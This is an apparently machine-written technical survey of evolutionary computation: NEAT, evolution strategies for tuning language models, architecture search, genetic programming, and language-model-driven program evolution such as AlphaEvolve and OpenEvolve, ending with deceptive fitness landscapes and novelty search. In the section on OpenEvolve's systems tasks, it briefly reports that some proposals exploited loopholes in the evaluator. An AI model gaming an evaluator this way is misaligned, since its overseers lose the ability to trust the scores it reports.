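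A new unit or connection usually lowers a network's score until its weights have adjusted. NEAT gives new wiring several generations to improve by having networks compete mainly within species of similarly wired networks. It divides each network's score by the number of networks in its species, then allots offspring to each species according to the sum of these adjusted scores. A species of 50 networks therefore gets no more offspring than a species of five with the same average score.

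NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden units and adds structure by mutation, so the search begins with as few weights as possible. On XOR, it succeeded in all 100 runs after an average of 4,755 evaluations. The solutions had 2.35 hidden units on average, although one is enough if the inputs also connect directly to the output.

A harder test was to balance two poles of different lengths on a moving cart. The best earlier method, ESP, evolves the weights of a network with fixed wiring. When the network received the velocities of the cart and poles, NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations on average and ESP needed 3,800, which is not a significant difference. Without the velocities, NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations and ESP needed 169,466. Stanley and Miikkulainen attribute this gap to ESP getting stuck and having to restart about four times per solution, which NEAT never did. Apart from the restarts,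 the two methods were about equally fast.

They also removed parts of NEAT one at a time and repeated the easier version of the task.

| Version | Evaluations per success | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random initial wiring | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random initial wiring, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Fixed wiring with ten hidden units | 30,239 | 80% |

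Starting with small networks and growing them made the most difference to NEAT's performance. Crossover helped, but NEAT without it still beat every other reduced version by a wide margin. The evidence for species is weaker than it looks. New structure could not survive without species, so the version without them had to start from random wiring. It is fairer to compare it with the version that had species and also started from random wiring. That version failed in one of 20 runs, against five of 20 without species, and successful runs were similarly fast in both. These figures all come from a single task. NEAT nevertheless became widely used, including in novelty search, which rewards new behaviour instead of higher scores.

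### Indirect encodings

NEAT uses a direct encoding, which lists every connection in the network. An indirect encoding instead stores rules for building the network. Cellular Encoding, an indirect method that preceded NEAT, evolved programs that grow a network from a single cell by repeated division. These programs could reuse the same instructions in several parts of the network.

HyperNEAT, a 2009 extension of NEAT, gives every unit of a large network a position in space. A second, much smaller network takes the positions of two units as input and outputs the weight of the connection between them. NEAT evolves only the small network. Its units can use different activation functions, such as a bell curve for symmetry or a sine wave for repetition.

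Fully connecting two layers of 10,000 units, each arranged as a 100 by 100 grid, takes 100 million weights, far too many for a direct encoding. A small network can set them all with one rule, such as making each weight smaller as the distance between the two grid positions grows. One mutation can then widen or narrow the reach of every unit at once. The same rule can also set the weights for a finer grid without further evolution, although the larger network may not perform as well.

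Indirect encodings give less control over individual weights. If the task needs one connection to differ from its neighbours, the small network that generates the weights has to encode that exception as part of a smooth pattern, which may take many extra units. Indirect encodings therefore suit tasks with regular structure, such as images or symmetrical robots. Stanley and Miikkulainen chose a direct encoding for NEAT partly because indirect ones can bias the search in unpredictable ways. A compact encoding doesn't guarantee a faster search either. Cellular Encoding needed 840,000 evaluations on the harder pole-balancing task, 25 times as many as NEAT.

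### Evolution strategies for large networks

When the wiring is fixed, a form of evolution strategy can adjust all the weights together. It keeps one current network and repeats four steps:

```
make N copies and add different random noise to the weights of each
score every copy
standardise the scores (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation)
move the current weights by the score-weighted average of the noise
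```

As a formula, the last step is

new θ = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

where θ is the list of current weights, ε₁ to ε_N are the lists of random numbers, Z₁ to Z_N are the standardised scores and α sets the step size. The copies that the evaluator scores have weights θ + σε, where σ sets the size of the noise. Unlike the older (μ, λ) strategies, this one has no surviving individuals. Good copies pull the current network towards them, bad copies push it away, and all of them then disappear.

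Suppose a network has two weights and the four noise lists are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2. Real noise is drawn from a bell curve, but these values keep the arithmetic short. The standardised scores are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Multiplying each noise list by its standardised score and averaging the results gives (0.89, 0.45). The first weight moves twice as far as the second because raising it improved the average score by twice as much.

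The update estimates a gradient. Near θ, the score changes by roughly σ times g·ε, where g is the gradient and g·ε is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Multiplying this change by ε and averaging over many draws leaves σg, because the entries of ε are independent and the cross terms cancel. If the score jumps instead of varying smoothly, the method follows the gradient of the average score over the noisy copies.

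The method also runs well on many computers at once. Computers that share their random seeds can regenerate one another's noise, so each has to send only its score. With 30 copies, they exchange 30 numbers per step, however large the network is. Backpropagation on many machines has to combine gradients that contain one number for every weight. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues used the method to train deep networks for games and control. Their results were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, which also learns from a score but usually uses backpropagation.

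However, an estimate from few copies is very noisy. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that when the score is locally linear and each noise list is tried with both signs, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of noise lists. For one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and 30 noise lists, the typical error is about 750 times as long as the gradient. A language model has hundreds of such matrices, so a small population would seem unable to train one.

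### Tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies with a population of 30 to train all the weights of seven language models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared evolution strategies with two reinforcement learning methods, giving every method the same number of evaluations. One of the two was GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely.

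Evolution strategies produced the highest accuracy on all seven models, raising it by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 21.4 for the better GRPO setting. Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution strategy settings for every model but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each. In a second task that rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this in the reported runs, even without a penalty.

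Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got a different result. They compared Qiu and colleagues' code with another implementation of GRPO on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases. They describe evolution strategies as within three to four points of GRPO, but the gap was 22 points on Countdown with the Llama model. Qiu and colleagues also tested both models and one of the four tasks.

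| Countdown accuracy (%) | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The two studies differ mostly in their GRPO results. On the Llama model, their results for evolution strategies are nearly the same, but their GRPO figures differ by 23 points. The large advantage of evolution strategies in the first study may therefore be due largely to a weak GRPO baseline.

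A third comparison falls between these two. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 100 steps, evolution strategies were behind GRPO on chemistry and slightly ahead on the other three tasks. After 300 steps, they were ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

Hoy and colleagues also help explain how 30 copies can be enough. If most directions in the space of weights hardly affect the task, errors in those directions do little harm, and the weights drift at random. Their theory predicts that after T steps the drift has a squared length of α²dT/N. With their settings and d = 4 billion, that gives a length of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured changes were 87.28 and 173.00. Nearly all of the movement was therefore random drift, which meaningless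 scores would also have produced. GRPO reached similar accuracy while moving the weights by only 1.84 in total.

### Forgetting and cost

Drift that is harmless for one task can damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues tuned a model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Under evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that results from one model, one small training set and one test cannot distinguish general forgetting from overfitting.

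Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, with 100 steps of evolution strategies for each. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, whereas with GRPO it rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, scores rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. With 300 steps per task, evolution strategies clearly reduced performance on earlier tasks. Evolution strategies can therefore weaken existing abilities, but the loss depends on the ability tested and on how long training continues.

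By the same formula, a larger population reduces the drift, whose length is inversely proportional to the square root of N. Larger populations used to be impractical because every copy needed its own random number for each weight. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each matrix by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row of them. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the copies can share most of the computation. The average over many copies can still change the matrix in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that EGGROLL adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate at this width. They also construct a function on which EGGROLL pushes the weights away from the best solution, but this cannot happen if the score is quadratic over the range of the noise.

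On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-weight model tuned with EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy, against 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. The model was RWKV-7, a recurrent design that needs little memory for each answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could generate only 64. The advantage depends partly on the model, since the two methods performed about equally on Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design. Sarkar and colleagues also tuned a 14-billion-weight RWKV model and raised its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 13% to 30%, but they could not compare this with GRPO, which needed too much memory.

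EGGROLL can also train a language model from scratch. Using about a million copies of a small network that does only integer arithmetic, it reached 3.40 bits per byte on text prediction (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation, but it needed around 180 times as many GPU-hours. The extra computation could make sense where data is scarce and computing power is plentiful, or where the network has no usable gradient, but not otherwise.

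*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that tuning with standard evolution strategies also often takes many GPU-hours, so people without many processors face long waits. Kaya and Hashemi reduce the computation by scoring each noise list once, instead of once with each sign, and comparing each copy with the average of the others. Given equal time, their method did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

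A more specific advantage of evolution strategies may be that the models they train give more varied answers. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, evolution strategies consistently beat reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This is useful when a program can check the attempts and discard the wrong ones, but less so when a user needs one reliable answer.

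### Searching for architectures

Other researchers evolved only the network's architecture and trained its weights with backpropagation. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real et al., 2019) describes the best-known example, regularised evolution. The algorithm chooses a parent by tournament, copies it with one random change, trains the copy and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest architecture instead of the worst, so a design that scored well by luck persists only if its descendants also score well when trained from scratch. The resulting image classifiers were among the best of their time.

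Much of that success may have come from the set of architectures that the researchers allowed. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar found that random search with early stopping of poor candidates did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on an image task and a language task.

Random search did better still with shared weights, where every candidate is part of one large network. Each training step selects a random candidate and updates only the weights it uses. The search can then score many architectures without training each one separately, and train only the most promising from scratch. ENAS relies on reinforcement learning, so this result did not directly test regularised evolution. But the result made random search a necessary control for any method of this kind, much as simple baselines are for systems that evolve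 code.

Language models now propose architectures by writing the code that defines the network, and some systems use them in place of random mutation. In *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models*, Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) search for better layer widths. They give a 7-billion-parameter language model the code of an image classifier, its accuracy and a higher target, and ask for a better version. They train each valid proposal for one pass through the data, then train the language model on the proposals that improved.

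Only 20 of the 220 proposals were valid, mostly because changing the width of one layer requires matching changes in others. The best one reached 31.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, against 25.0% for the best network in the starting population. These accuracies were measured after only one training pass, and the ranking could change after full training. The starting population came from a conventional program that changes widths at random and adjusts the other layers to match. The natural control would be to give that program another 220 tries, since almost all of them would produce valid networks.

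## Evolving programs, from random edits to language models

Most of the proposals from Uzun and colleagues' language model failed because they lacked the necessary matching changes. Random edits had this problem earlier, and it is worse for them. Genetic programming represents programs as trees, which keeps every child program well-formed but can't ensure that it is useful.

### Random edits to program trees

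The tree for max(x\*x, x+3\*y) has nine nodes: four operations and five variables or constants. Subtree crossover picks a random node in each parent and swaps the branches that start there. If it picks 3\*y in this tree and y−1 in x\*(y−1), the children are max(x\*x, x+(y−1)) and x\*(3\*y). Mutation replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. Every function has to accept whatever value a branch returns, so designers often redefine division to give a fixed number when the divisor is zero.

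Suppose the evaluator tests max(x\*x, x+3\*y) with x from 5 to 10 and y from 0 to 3. The first branch always gives the larger value, so the five nodes of the second branch have no effect and most edits to them do nothing. Edits to the other four nodes can change the output a great deal. For example, replacing x\*x with x+x changes it on every test. If the program was already fairly good, such a large change will usually make it worse.

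Random edits are even less useful in longer programs. For example, storing a value in a new format may require changes in ten places, while a random edit changes only one. Designers can restrict the search to edits that make sense for the problem, but Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, point out that defining those edits takes deep expertise and makes the method hard to scale to complex programs.

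### Bloat

Evolved trees tend to keep growing after their scores have stopped rising, a problem called bloat. One cause is that useless code makes crossover less likely to disrupt useful code. Suppose the inactive branch in the example has grown from 5 nodes to 95 and still never affects the output. A random crossover point now falls on one of the four active nodes about 4% of the time, compared with 44% in the short program. Both programs have the same score, but the long program's offspring keep that score more often, so its descendants spread.

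A second cause is that many more long programs than short ones produce a given behaviour, so a search that drifts among programs with equal scores tends to move towards long ones.

Bloat slows down every evaluation and makes the result harder to read. Users can limit the depth of the trees or subtract a penalty from the score for each node. If the penalty is too high, the search settles on tiny programs that don't solve the problem, since deleting nodes is easier than improving the output. A milder option is to favor the shorter program only when two have the same score.

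### Letting a language model write the edit

A language model trained on human code tends to propose edits that a programmer might make. It can change a variable everywhere it occurs, or replace a slow loop with a library call and adjust the lines around it. Lehman and colleagues were among the first to use a language model for mutation, in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They evolved programs that control simulated robots. Selection works the same way as with random edits, but far more of the edited programs run and have some chance of being better.

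Each edit now requires a call to a language model, which takes much more computation than swapping two branches. The proposed edits can also lack variety. Aït Aoudia and colleagues warn that when several copies of a model are not assigned approaches, they tend to converge on similar methods.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets the language model change only one function in a fixed program. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The evolved function gives each point a priority, and the fixed program adds points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. Every working proposal therefore produces a valid set, and its score is the size of that set. FunSearch found new cap sets and better rules for packing items into bins.

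Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change much more of a program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), who developed it at Google DeepMind, compare the two systems in *AlphaEvolve* as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that can change | One Python function, 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Model calls needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time per evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or accelerators |
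| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, background material and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or several |

### One proposal's path through AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that trains an image classifier. The user adds comment lines to mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, in this case the network and its training settings. The rest of the code, including the function that scores the result, stays fixed. The starting program can be crude but must be complete.

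To make a proposal, AlphaEvolve first takes a parent program from its database, along with other programs as inspiration. In the example, the parent has three blocks of layers and an accuracy of 86.2%, and an earlier program has an accuracy of 79.6%. The prompt contains both programs and their scores, and can also include equations or research papers. In the commercial version, the prompt includes only the marked code by default, but Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends adding the fixed code for complex structural changes. AlphaEvolve can also evolve the prompt's instructions, which are kept in a separate database.

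A language model then writes the edit. The 2025 system used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Each edit specifies the exact text to find and its replacement. In the example, the model doubles the number of blocks to six and switches to a training method that discourages large weights. A larger network is more likely to overfit, and the new training method counteracts this. Random mutation would rarely make both changes at once.

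The evaluator runs the new program in stages, starting with small or easy tests, and only programs that do well go on to the next stage. Suppose a quick test takes one minute, a full test takes an hour and one proposal in ten passes the quick test. Evaluating 1,000 proposals then takes about 117 hours instead of 1,000. But a program that does poorly on small cases and well on large ones never reaches the full test. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.

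Finally, the program and its scores go into the database, where the program can become a parent or an inspiration. The database divides programs among islands, groups that evolve mostly separately, so that one early success can't take over the whole population. It is also based partly on MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates into many kinds and keeps the best of each. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits that can define those kinds.

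Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and ran each version three times. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they used only a small model, left out the background material or allowed only one function to change. Results also got worse without evolution, when every proposal started from the original program.

### Evolving an answer or a search for one

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. Adam Zsolt Wagner had helped to develop the system, while Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao are mathematicians from outside Google.

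FunSearch's developers illustrate their approach with the problem of connecting 50 points with as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a four-edge cycle. A conventional evolutionary algorithm could encode the graph directly, using one bit for each of the 1,225 possible edges. FunSearch would instead evolve a program that constructs the graph. The best graph has a short description as code, but many of the irregular graphs where a hill climber gets stuck probably do not, so searching among programs may avoid them.

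A third approach is to evolve a program that searches for the graph. Georgiev and colleagues call this search mode and used it whenever they only wanted a good construction. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score is the quality of the best construction it finds. The language model takes a long time to write each program, but the program can then test millions of constructions.

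Programs that search broadly tend to do best early, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to do best later. The final construction may therefore depend on a sequence of programs, and the last one might achieve little from a random start. This makes it hard to tell why the search succeeded, but anyone can still check the construction.

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve must write one program that works for every problem size, and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. This is harder, but the result can be a general formula instead of a single example. The finite field Kakeya problem is to find how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction, and AlphaEvolve produced a general construction for it. Deep Think, another Google system, proved that the construction works, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form that a computer can check. AlphaEvolve's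 construction for a related problem led Tao to write a separate paper.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems and improved on several, but fell short on others. Georgiev and colleagues found that it sometimes struggled when the score did not rise smoothly towards a good solution. They also think that experts could probably have achieved some of the improvements with conventional methods. Novikov and colleagues report that, on an earlier set of more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of these gains were very small, such as lowering an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

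For Georgiev and colleagues, the main advantage is that one system can work on many problems, usually with no more than a few hours of preparation for each. On an easy problem, they beat the published bound with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model, though on a harder one the same model missed the most elaborate constructions. However, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The two accounts may cover different work, since a first evaluator can be quick to write even if correcting it takes months.

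### Multiplying matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels reduces the 4×4 case to 49. Finding such a method amounts to writing a particular three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication for each term.

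Novikov and colleagues again evolved a search program, starting from a standard one that looks for such sums by following a gradient. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the program's optimiser, starting values and loss function. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of terms and how often the program reached it. It also rounded every entry to an integer or half-integer, so that the method would be exact. For matrices of complex numbers, the evolved program found a sum with 48 terms.

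AlphaEvolve lowered the best known number of multiplications needed to multiply matrices for 14 of the sizes tested, and matched it for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices. Google published the methods, so anyone can verify them by multiplying out the terms, without having to trust the company.

The practical benefit of going from 49 to 48 multiplications is small. The new method saves about 10% of the multiplications when applied repeatedly to 1,024 by 1,024 complex matrices. For real matrices it saves nothing at any practical size, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Novikov and colleagues note that other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications, but they cannot be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

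### Scheduling in Google's data centres

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are free, those processors go to waste. An early version of AlphaEvolve produced a formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c and m are the shares of the machine's free processing capacity and free memory that the job needs. Borg favours machines with higher scores. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free scores −3, because the job would take half of each. A machine with 4 processors and 40 GB free scores −5.8, because the job would take half of the processors but only a tenth of the memory. The formula penalises placements that would use up one resource much faster than the other.

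Novikov and colleagues started from the formula Google was already using and evolved it in a simulator. They tested the new formula on held-out recent workloads, then used it throughout Google's data centres. They report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it had been in use for more than a year by May 2025. Outsiders cannot check the company's claim, although measurements after deployment are stronger evidence than a simulation.

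The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad proposal could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

Google also claims that AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations used to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it helped speed up the training of its own language model. A third result, a simpler circuit for Google's AI chips, is less impressive because software used later in the design process independently found the same simplification.

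### Placing experts on GPUs

Researchers outside Google have obtained similar results with open-source software. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied OpenEvolve, which is modelled on AlphaEvolve, to 11 problems in computer systems. One involved mixture-of-experts models, which are language models that send each piece of text to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. To spread the work evenly, a balancing program copies the busiest experts and assigns each copy to a GPU. It has to run again whenever the load changes.

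The search began with a program published by the AI company DeepSeek. The program assigns experts one at a time to the least busy GPU and takes about 540 milliseconds. Cheng and colleagues also had access to an unpublished program from a leading AI lab that took 19.6 milliseconds. It sorts the experts by load and assigns them to GPUs in a zigzag order. With four GPUs and eight experts whose loads run from 8 down to 1, the first four experts go to GPUs 1 to 4 and the next four go to GPUs 4 to 1, so each GPU has a total load of 9. Assigning both groups in the same direction would give total loads of 12, 10, 8 and 6.

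OpenEvolve also arrived at the zigzag, and its final program took 3.7 milliseconds with the same balance. The search took 300 iterations and about five hours, and cost less than $10. Cheng and colleagues describe the program as five times faster than the lab's, which matches these times, but their summary table lists it as only two times faster. It is about 146 times faster than DeepSeek's program, and much of that gain comes from replacing a slow Python loop. All of these times come from tests in a 168-line simulator, not a working language model service.

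A follow-up paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), reports 1.51 milliseconds with ShinkaEvolve, another open system. Most of the OpenEvolve search may have been unnecessary. *ContextEvolve* (2026) reports that in its tests on this task, OpenEvolve found the zigzag within ten iterations and then produced only minor variations until its budget ran out.

Cheng and colleagues think the language models are very unlikely to have seen the lab's program, since it was private. But dealing in alternating directions is a familiar idea, used in sports drafts, so the models could have learned it elsewhere. In another task, scheduling database transactions as they arrive, OpenEvolve only reproduced a published algorithm, which Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably learned in training.

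Results on the other tasks were mixed. For jobs on cheap cloud machines that can be withdrawn at any time, the evolved policy saved 7% more on average than the best published policy. On a compression task, the evolved program used about as much space as the baseline but made the language model's predictions 14.2% worse by a standard measure. Some proposals in these searches also exploited loopholes in the evaluator.

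### Designing wireless receivers

The AI Telco Engineer, built by Aït Aoudia and colleagues at NVIDIA, gives coding agents more time to work on each proposal. In every generation, a language model suggests several distinct ideas and assigns each one to several agents. The agents write, test and revise their programs before submitting them, and a conventional optimiser can then tune the numerical settings. A good idea is therefore less likely to be lost because of one poor implementation.

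Agents may receive earlier programs to build on, but not their scores. Aït Aoudia and colleagues found that showing the scores encouraged agents to make small changes to an existing program instead of trying the new idea. AlphaEvolve does include scores in its prompts. The evaluator measures both performance and complexity, such as running time, and the user receives a set of programs with different trade-offs between the two.

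The first task was to design an equaliser, which corrects the distortion that a radio signal picks up on its way to the receiver. The evolved programs performed better than the best known methods, and their delay was 3.6 times shorter than that of the strongest existing method. The second task was to design a receiver that works without pilots, the known reference signals that receivers normally use to measure how the channel has distorted the message. Previously, only neural networks could do this. The evolved programs performed about as well as the neural networks, and they consist of explicit steps that an engineer can examine.

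Aït Aoudia and colleagues made these measurements themselves in a simulator. They have published their code, so others can repeat the tests. They also caution that algorithms that work in simulation may behave unexpectedly in a complete system.

### Commercial release and open systems

Google offered AlphaEvolve to cloud customers as a private preview in December 2025. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced its general release on 9 July 2026 in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the language models, the program database and the software that builds the prompts. Customers provide a starting program and an evaluator, which can run on their own computers. The quality of the result therefore still depends on the customer's evaluator.

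Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an impact report from May, claims gains in many fields. In a power grid problem, a neural network found workable solutions in more than 88% of cases, up from 14%. Changes to a DNA sequencing model reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4%, and the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. These claims by Google and its customers compare AlphaEvolve's results with earlier systems, so they do not show what engineers could have achieved with the same time and money.

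In the July announcement, one customer, a laboratory at Old Dominion University, says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a mortality model from the 1990s with no prior knowledge of the literature. This claim needs particular caution because Gemini could have learned the model from its training data, even if the laboratory left that literature out of the prompt.

Several open systems now offer similar methods. OpenEvolve implements the main ideas of AlphaEvolve, although Cheng and colleagues noted in October 2025 that it did not evolve its prompts. ShinkaEvolve is designed to find good programs with fewer proposals. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a third system, which combines islands with openly available language models. Its developers report that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, but the two systems may have used different amounts of computation. Under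 matched settings and budgets, CodeEvolve beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine.

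## When better scores lead away from the goal

Uneven scores, which sometimes hindered AlphaEvolve, are one obstacle to a search. Another is a deceptive fitness function, whose scores rise smoothly in the wrong direction, so that selection moves the population away from the best candidate. Such a function may still rank the best candidate first, whereas in specification gaming the score itself is wrong.

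### A four-bit trap

Suppose candidates are four-bit strings. The string 1111 scores 4, and every other string scores 3 minus its number of ones. The second-best string is therefore 0000, which has no bit in common with the best.

Averaging the scores of all strings that share a pattern shows how selection affects part of a string. The pattern 0\*\*\* covers the eight strings that start with 0. One scores 3, three score 2, three score 1 and one scores 0, for an average of 1.5. Of the eight strings that start with 1, 1111 scores 4, one scores 2, three score 1 and three score 0, for an average of 1.125.

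| Positions fixed | Zeros | Average score | Ones | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0\*\*\* | 1.5 | 1\*\*\* | 1.125 |
| 2 | 00\*\* | 2 | 11\*\* | 1.25 |
| 3 | 000\* | 2.5 | 111\* | 2 |
| 4 | 0000 | 3 | 1111 | 4 |

Mixed patterns such as 01\*\* also have lower average scores than the pattern with zeros in the same fixed positions, wherever those positions are. A score is fully deceptive if, for every set of positions smaller than the whole string, the pattern with the highest average differs from the best string at every position in the set. The four-bit trap is fully deceptive.

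In a large population where all 16 strings are equally common, roulette-wheel selection draws 57% of the parents from strings that start with 0, because those strings hold 12 of the 21 points. If crossover then mixes the positions thoroughly, the share of ones falls from 50% to 43% in the first generation, then to 33% and 22% in the next two. Although no string is more likely than 1111 to become a parent, crossover breaks it up faster than selection copies it, so its share of the population drops from 6.3% to 3.4% in one generation.

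Once every string is 0000, mutation has to flip all four bits at once to solve the trap. This is easy enough in a four-bit string, but a longer string can contain many traps. If a 40-bit string contains ten traps and each bit flips with a probability of one in 40, mutation solves a given trap and leaves the other 36 bits unchanged about once in 6.4 million tries.

### Deceptive, rugged and flat landscapes

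*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) traces the original definition of deception to Goldberg's 1987 work. Goldberg started from Holland's building blocks and called a problem deceptive if combining the small blocks that score well does not lead to the best solution. Whitley concluded in 1991 that only problems with some deception are challenging, but Grefenstette and others thought researchers had overestimated the importance of deception.

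Simple cases support the doubters, because deception in this sense is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a problem hard. A random population of 50 contains the solution to a single four-bit trap about 96% of the time, and elitism then keeps it. The averages in the table also cover all possible strings, but selection compares only the strings in the population. If more than about 58% of the bits in the starting population are ones, 1111 is common enough to reverse the averages, and the same algorithm reaches it.

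Now suppose that a string of 40 ones scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Patterns made of ones have higher average scores than any others, because only they include the winning string, so this score is not deceptive by Goldberg's definition. The search is still difficult because the landscape is flat, which leaves it no signal to follow until it happens upon the one winning string among 1.1 trillion.

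In a rugged landscape, neighbouring candidates often have very different scores and local optima are common. The four-bit trap is mostly smooth by this definition, because each added 1 lowers the score by exactly one point until the last. Vié and colleagues would call it rugged, because they use the word for any landscape with more than one peak. The narrower definition separates ruggedness from deception, which helps in choosing a remedy. A finer score can help on a flat landscape, and larger mutations can jump between nearby peaks on a rugged one, but the search has to keep some candidates that score worse to escape a deceptive slope.

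Lehman and Stanley use a much looser definition, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve it in a reasonable time. This covers all three kinds of landscape and makes deceptive problems hard by definition. But their main experiment involves deception in the stricter sense, where local improvements lead away from the goal.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy is to stop rewarding progress. Novelty search selects candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already seen. The user has to choose a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did, and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. A candidate's novelty is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

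novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, which permanently stores candidates that were novel enough when they first appeared. Without an archive, the population could cycle between the same behaviours.

Suppose that earlier robots stopped 2, 3 and 4 metres along a corridor and the goal is at 5 metres. With k = 2, a new robot that stops at 3 metres has a novelty of 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. One that overshoots and stops at 10 metres has a novelty of 6.5. A fitness function based on distance to the goal would rank the first robot higher, while novelty search ranks the second higher. Novelty search checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

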